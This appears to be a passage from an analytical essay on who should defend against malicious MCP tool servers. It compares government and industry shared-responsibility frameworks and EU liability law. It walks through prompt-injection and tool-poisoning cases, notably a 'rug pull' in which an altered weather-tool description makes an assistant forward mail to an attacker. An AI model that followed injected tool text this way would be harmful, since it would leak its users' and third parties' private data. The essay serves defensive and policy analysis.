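The NSA's recommendations assume that an organisation has already decided to use agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the NSA and four other agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, begins with whether to use them at all. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. They also suggest considering other solutions first, such as dropping a repetitive process that has little value.

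Many organisations have probably gone further already. About half of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed worked on projects with sensitive data, and 38% worked on production systems, although their agents may not have had access to either. The agencies themselves say that agents now support mission-critical work.

For organisations that go ahead, the agencies recommend starting with little access and autonomy, expanding both only when evaluations justify it, and reducing them after failures. Agents should use only approved versions of approved tools. The organisation should also rewrite tool descriptions in a standard form without persuasive language, which would counter the promotional descriptions that Zong and colleagues tested.

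The agencies also say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. They recommend basing this decision on an action's likely impact and how easily someone could reverse it. Deleting critical records or sending data out of the network would require approval, while reading a public web page might not. If the organisation chooses these actions well, its staff will see fewer approval prompts, and a larger share of them will matter.

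One of the agencies' hypothetical cases shows why approval alone isn't enough. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. To limit such damage, the agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, the least access its task requires and credentials that expire when the job is done. They also recommend preventing agents from changing the logs.

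The joint guidance includes no tests of these measures either. The agencies say that methods for evaluating agents are still evolving, and that gaps in them make it "nearly impossible" to validate agents' security reliably. Their advice therefore rests largely on experience with other software. That experience is a sound basis for limiting access but a weaker one for relying on monitoring, because a hijacked agent may do nothing that looks unusual. A small organisation that can't take every step should therefore start by removing tools and permissions its agents don't need, and then sandbox what remains.

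## Who should be responsible for which part of the defence?

An organisation can remove a tool it doesn't need on its own, but most other defences depend on somebody else. A user can't make her host compare tool descriptions between launches, and a host's developer can't make a registry recheck its listings. Unless the parties agree on who does which job, each may assume that another is doing it.

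There was a similar argument over cloud computing. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) recalls that when companies first moved their systems to outside providers, people were unsure whether the provider or the customer was liable for a breach. Both turned out to be liable, and the industry developed shared responsibility models, which set out each side's security tasks. Several groups have now tried to do the same for AI and agents.

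### The published proposals

Zhao and colleagues divide the work among four parties. They call registries the first line of defence and ask them to audit servers before listing them and monitor them afterwards. They give hosts the most duties, including checking settings, sorting servers by how far they can be trusted and inspecting messages in both directions. In their view, model providers should train models to treat text from servers with caution, and users should be wary of attractive servers, read the source code of local ones and run them with few privileges.

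The researchers also call on protocol designers to help but give them no specific task, and they don't treat deploying organisations as a separate party. Under their scheme the registry, the host and the model would all examine the same poisoned description, and it's unclear who would be responsible if all three missed it. The researchers work at universities in Singapore and Beijing and have no obvious commercial interest in how responsibility is divided. Their least realistic demand is that users read source code, since most of the developers and researchers in Song and colleagues' study failed to find the malicious servers that way.

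The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group under the standards body OASIS, assigns most of the work to the organisations that deploy agents. According to CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), these organisations must verify signatures before installing a server, keep a list of approved servers with documented reviews, and fix the exact version of every component. They must also run servers and hosts in trusted execution environments, hardware that isolates a program even from whoever operates the machine. A ten-person firm could not do all this, though a bank probably could.

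Companies that develop servers must sign their code and list its components. The paper warns against relying solely on the user, who may tire of security prompts, or on the model's training, which is "not ironclad". Its list of controls gives public registries no duties of their own.

Some of these duties fall on the attacker when the server is malicious. For example, CoSAI suggests that a server could ask the user to confirm risky actions, but an attacker who runs the server has no reason to add that step.

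The paper's three editors work for Nvidia, Anthropic and Google, and its contributors include staff of IBM, Amazon, Cisco and PayPal. Several of these companies sell models, hosts or cloud services to the organisations that would have to do the work. They also use agents themselves, so their interests are mixed. The paper predates the July revision of MCP, and *Update MCP Security Whitepaper for 2026-07-28*, by imolloy, lists the parts that need changing.

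CoSAI's second, more ambitious attempt, the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), divides an AI system into five layers, from the business that uses it down to the model. Its goal is "exactly one accountable party per component". The accountable party must answer for the result, even if someone else does the work.

The framework's main example is a prompt injection that makes a customer service chatbot reveal personal data:

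- The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The cloud provider is accountable for isolating customers from one another.
- The application developer is accountable for the guardrails and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- The deploying organisation is accountable for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may reach and responding to the incident.

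This helps decide who repairs what, but it gives the victim four parties to pursue and no way to divide the loss among them. CoSAI leaves liability to law and contracts.

The rule of one accountable party also fails for malicious tools. One of the framework's tables makes the application developer accountable for plugins and data connections. Another makes the agent platform accountable for "tool-calling prompts" when a customer builds on a managed platform. A poisoned tool description arrives through a plugin and becomes part of the prompt, so either party could be accountable for it. The framework gives no separate role to tool authors or the registries that list their tools.

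The framework also assigns accountability according to how independent the agent is. When a person starts every action, the user or organisation is accountable for it. When the agent carries out approved plans or works under supervision, the application developer is accountable. For the most autonomous agents, the developer and the agent platform share accountability, which contradicts the rule that only one party should be accountable.

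CoSAI's members again have an interest in how responsibility is assigned. The framework's contributors include staff of Cisco, Intel and Meta, and its reviewers include staff of Google, Amazon and Anthropic. Meta became a premier sponsor of CoSAI in February 2026. But the framework makes model providers accountable for susceptibility to injection, which a provider that was only protecting itself would be unlikely to choose. The commitment places little burden on them so far, because the framework is voluntary and sets no penalty.

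The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that also offers training and certificates, holds an autonomous agent's owner ultimately accountable, whereas CoSAI's framework moves accountability towards the companies that built the agent as its autonomy increases. The Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) starts from an earlier scheme that spreads 247 security objectives across five roles, such as model provider and customer. It adds an "Agent Owner", who has ultimate accountability for everything the agent does and can't delegate it.

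OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, organises its advice by risk. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten, including hijacked goals, misused tools and supply chain weaknesses. It gives the GitHub demonstration as an example of a supply chain weakness. That category doesn't establish whether GitHub, the host or the user should have prevented it, and each could have done something.

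SC Media reports that OWASP's recommended measures include signed manifests, lists of approved components, sandboxes and kill switches. Tool poisoning is third on OWASP's separate list for MCP, which is still in beta. OWASP comes closest to assigning duties in *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers 1.0* (2025), which addresses the people who deploy the servers. The reviewers of the agentic list came from government and research institutes as well as from vendors such as Microsoft, Amazon and the agent security company Zenity.

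The large providers have published less about agents. CoSAI notes that Amazon's cloud division had no shared responsibility model for AI as of May 2026. Microsoft has one for Azure, but *Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, which proposes a broader framework, points out that Microsoft's model predates agents. In an account of its own use of MCP, Microsoft lists what can go wrong at each layer, such as tool text steering the model or credentials that grant too much access, but does not divide responsibility for defence between itself and its customers.

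Providers have been clearer when somebody reported a problem. According to flyingpenguin, LangChain, which makes a popular framework for building agents, said that validating input was the application author's job. Anthropic took the same position in the dispute over launching local servers. Both answers leave the work to the companies' users, which benefits the companies.

| Proposal | Who gets the main duties | Who gets little or nothing | Proposer's interest |
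|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Registries and hosts | Protocol designers, deploying organisations | None obvious |
| CoSAI's MCP paper | Deploying organisations | Public registries, model providers | Contributors' employers sell models, hosts and cloud services |
| CoSAI's framework | Application developers, joined by agent platforms at high autonomy | Tool authors, registries | Much the same, though model providers accept some accountability |
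| Cloud Security Alliance | The agent's owner | Tool authors and registries, which are not among the five roles | Offers training and certificates |
| OWASP's lists | No party in particular | Everyone, except in the guide for deployers | Some reviewers work for vendors |
| Anthropic's and LangChain's replies | Developers who use their software | The companies themselves | Direct |

### Four principles for dividing the work

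These proposals differ partly because they rest on different ideas of fairness, which they mostly leave unstated.

One view is that responsibility should go to whoever can see the attack, since it's hard to blame someone for missing an attack they couldn't see. This points to the host, which handles every tool description and every call. But a company can choose how much it sees. If keeping full logs made a host's developer responsible for everything in them, the developer would have a reason to keep fewer. A fairer version would hold each party responsible for what it could reasonably have seen.

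A second principle, from the economics of law, is that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, as Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). If 2,000 people use the weather server and each spends five minutes reading a changed description properly, that takes about 167 hours in total. A registry's reviewer could read it once in five minutes, and a host could detect the change automatically. Users aren't good at inspecting tools, but on this view it would be wasteful to ask every user to do it even if they were.

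The easiest precaution may not prevent much harm. Reading a tool's description takes the registry five minutes, but it reveals nothing about new code on a remote server. Any comparison of precautions therefore has to include how much harm each one prevents, and for most of the controls in this field, nobody has measured that outside a laboratory.

Responsibility could instead fall on those who profit. A company that earns money from agents can pay for security and spread the cost of losses over its customers, while a volunteer who maintains a free server can't. This principle would make hosts and model providers responsible, but it would excuse a free public registry even where the registry was best placed to warn people. The attacker profits most from an attack but may be impossible to find.

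The last principle is that whoever chose to connect the tool should answer for it. This is close to the Cloud Security Alliance's idea of an owner, and it respects people's freedom to take risks with their own data. It suits an organisation with a security team and a purchasing process much better than it suits an individual, whose choice is barely informed. Some assistants also suggest servers in conversation, so the choice may not be entirely the individual's own.

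It also leaves out people who did not choose any of the tools. Ana never connected a weather server, but an attack on her sister's assistant could expose Ana's messages.

### Secure defaults or freedom for implementers

The same disagreement arises over the protocol and the official software kits. The NSA says MCP has a "flexible and underspecified design", which gives developers freedom but makes it unclear how to use the protocol safely. One response is to build more security into the protocol and the kits, where a few maintainers make decisions that thousands of developers inherit.

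Default restrictions protect developers who make no decision about security, including those who have never heard of tool poisoning. The NSA gives the example of a simple weather server that someone deploys without restrictions and later repurposes to handle sensitive data about people or assets at a location. Nobody may think to review the server's security at that point, so having restrictions from the start would be valuable.

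The same example also supports the other side, because the protocol's designers could not have known what the weather server would later be used for. MCP connects personal assistants, coding agents and private company databases, and a rule that is sensible for one may be useless or harmful for another. Compulsory logins would make little sense for a local server that only one person can reach. If every update triggered a compulsory prompt, users might get used to clicking through it. The maintainers also can't inspect every host, so hosts may ignore a strict rule.

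Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different decisions. The host or the deploying organisation should still decide whether a weather tool may run alongside a mail tool, because that depends on the user and the task. The need to check whether an approved tool description has changed hardly varies between settings. The protocol could require hosts to make that check, and the official kits could include it and turn it on by default, leaving developers free to turn it off deliberately.

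### A rug pull on the weather server

Suppose the stranger's weather server is remote. A month after the user approved it, its author adds the "relay" instruction to the tool's description, so that outgoing mail goes to him. The next morning the user asks her assistant to email the forecast to Ana.

The published proposals differ on who is responsible. Zhao and colleagues would hold the registry responsible first, because it should have been monitoring the server, and then the host. Under CoSAI's MCP paper, a deploying organisation should have verified the server, but there is little guidance for a private user. The guide described in the Center for Internet Security's *Securing the Integration Protocol* also addresses rug pulls through measures for organisations, including approved lists, signed components and checks on where software came from. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's model,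 the agent's owner would be accountable whatever the others had done.

CoSAI's framework doesn't make clear what an individual user is responsible for. For finished products such as Claude and ChatGPT, it lists plugins among the provider's responsibilities and configuration among the customer's. A server that the user added herself could count as either a plugin or configuration.

The table sets out what each party could do, using only controls described earlier.

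| Party | What it could observe | What it could stop | Loss it bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server's author | Everything | The whole attack, by not making the change | None unless someone identifies him |
| Protocol maintainers | Nothing about this server | Nothing directly, but they could require hosts to ask again after a change | Reputation |
| Registry | The new description, if it reconnects and checks | New installations, and existing ones if hosts check its removals | Reputation |
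| Host's developer | Both descriptions and the altered recipient, if the host stores and checks them | Use of the changed tool, or mail to an address the user never gave | Reputation, customers and possibly legal claims |
| Model provider | Usually only what the host sends, without the old description | Some attempts, by training the model to resist | Reputation, customers and possibly legal claims |
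| Individual user | Whatever the host shows her | The email, if the prompt shows the real recipient | Her private mail |
| Deploying organisation | Calls and connections, if it logs them | The attack, by keeping the weather tool away from mail or restricting recipients | Its data, and claims from customers |
| Ana | Nothing | Nothing | Her private messages |

The parties that could most easily prevent the attack risk mainly their reputations, while the user and Ana risk their private mail. This mismatch is the best argument for assigning duties explicitly. Market pressure alone is weak, because a user whose mail has gone to a stranger may never find out and so have no reason to switch to a safer host.

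The host's developer should have the first duty to defend against this attack. The host has received both descriptions, can compare them automatically and can hold the tool back before the model reads the new text. One developer's work would protect every user. The host is a strong candidate under three of the four principles. Under the fourth, one could object that the user chose to connect the server, but this objection is weak because she approved a different description.

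The other duties follow from what the host can't do well. Since many updates are harmless, a registry should review changed descriptions and publish the results, so that hosts don't have to ask users about each one. The protocol's maintainers should make the comparison a requirement. The model provider should train its models to resist the instruction and publish how often the models fail. The user should only have to answer specific questions, such as whether she meant to send mail to an unfamiliar address. If an organisation owned the assistant, it should also have decided beforehand whether to allow a stranger's weather tool in the same session as its mail.

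This division changes if the author keeps the old description and puts the instruction in the forecast, because the host then has no changed description to detect. The main protection becomes a rule about recipients, and more of the responsibility falls on whoever sets that rule. In an organisation that may be the security team, but for a personal assistant it is more likely to be the host's developer.

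If a tool's author changes nothing except to make its forecasts false, nobody else can be sure of noticing. A registry could compare the forecasts with another source, but honest forecasts differ too. No defender can reasonably be held responsible for detecting every such change, but defenders can still limit what depends on a single answer from a stranger's tool.

### What the law assigns

An attacker who steals mail commits a crime in most countries and would normally owe his victims compensation, but they may not be able to find him. It is harder to determine what the other parties legally owe. In the European Union, two laws adopted in 2024 partly settle this.

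The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. As adopted, it applies in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to design products according to their risks, supply them with secure default settings, take care when using third-party components, and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

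For commercial hosts that people install, the Act therefore favours secure defaults. It doesn't mention tool descriptions, so a regulator would have to decide whether a host that fails to detect a changed description meets the general requirements. It's also unclear whether a model's tendency to follow injected text counts as a vulnerability that the manufacturer must report.

The Act probably doesn't cover many of the available servers. It covers free and open-source software only when someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who publishes a weather server has no duties under it. Organisations that provide sustained support for open-source software meant for commercial use have lighter duties as "stewards", such as keeping a security policy and cooperating with authorities, and they don't face fines. The foundation that now houses MCP might count as a steward.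 The Act's introductory text says that merely hosting software in an open repository doesn't make a site its supplier, which would exempt many registries from a supplier's duties.

A remote server offered on its own also seems to fall outside the Act. The Act covers remote processing when a product can't work without it and the product's manufacturer is responsible for it. For example, the host's manufacturer isn't responsible in that sense for a third party's weather service.

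The revised Product Liability Directive deals with compensation. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. Manufacturers are liable for harm caused by defects, and the victim doesn't have to prove negligence. A product's security is one factor in whether it counts as defective. A manufacturer can't reduce its liability merely because a third party, such as an attacker, contributed to the harm.

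The directive gives only a limited remedy against the maker of an insecure host, because it covers only some kinds of harm. Companies can't claim under it, and individuals can claim only for death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. A user might have a claim if a hijacked agent deleted her family photographs, but if it forwarded her mail to a stranger, the loss of privacy would not be enough by itself. Neither would a purely financial loss. The directive therefore offers the least protection against the most typical harms from malicious tools.

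The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its own product can be liable for the software's defects. Supplying software in exchange for personal data generally counts as commercial activity, so a server can be commercial even if it is free of charge.

It is less clear whether a host's manufacturer would be liable for a server that the user connected. A manufacturer is liable for components that it integrates or allows others to integrate. But according to the directive's introductory text, making a connection technically possible, or failing to forbid it, doesn't count as consent. So supporting MCP would not make the manufacturer liable for every server. The user would have to show that the host itself was defective, perhaps because it hid the real recipient of an email. The manufacturer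 would be in a weaker position if its host had selected and installed the server for her.

For leaked personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation may matter more than either law. An organisation that handles personal data must protect it with appropriate security, and people can claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss. If a clinic's agent leaked Ana's messages, she could argue that the clinic should have kept unknown tools from accessing them. A claim against her sister would be harder, because the regulation exempts purely personal and household activities.

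The United States has no equivalent federal law on software security or product liability. Claims there depend mainly on contracts, negligence and state law, and software contracts often limit what a customer can recover.

CoSAI's framework includes no ruling on an agent hijacked by injected text, and there may not be one yet. The closest case is a Canadian decision that made an airline pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot misstated the refund policy for bereaved travellers. The ruling supports the idea that a business is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. But nobody had attacked that chatbot, so the decision doesn't show how a court would divide a loss among an airline, its model provider and the maker of a malicious tool. CoSAI also describes a car dealership whose chatbot agreed to sell a customer a new car for $1. That customer manipulated the chatbot and stood to gain,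 whereas a user with a poisoned weather tool is the victim.

CoSAI advises organisations to settle these questions in their contracts with each supplier. A large company can negotiate such terms, but an individual usually has to accept the host's terms as written and may have no contract with the stranger who wrote the server.
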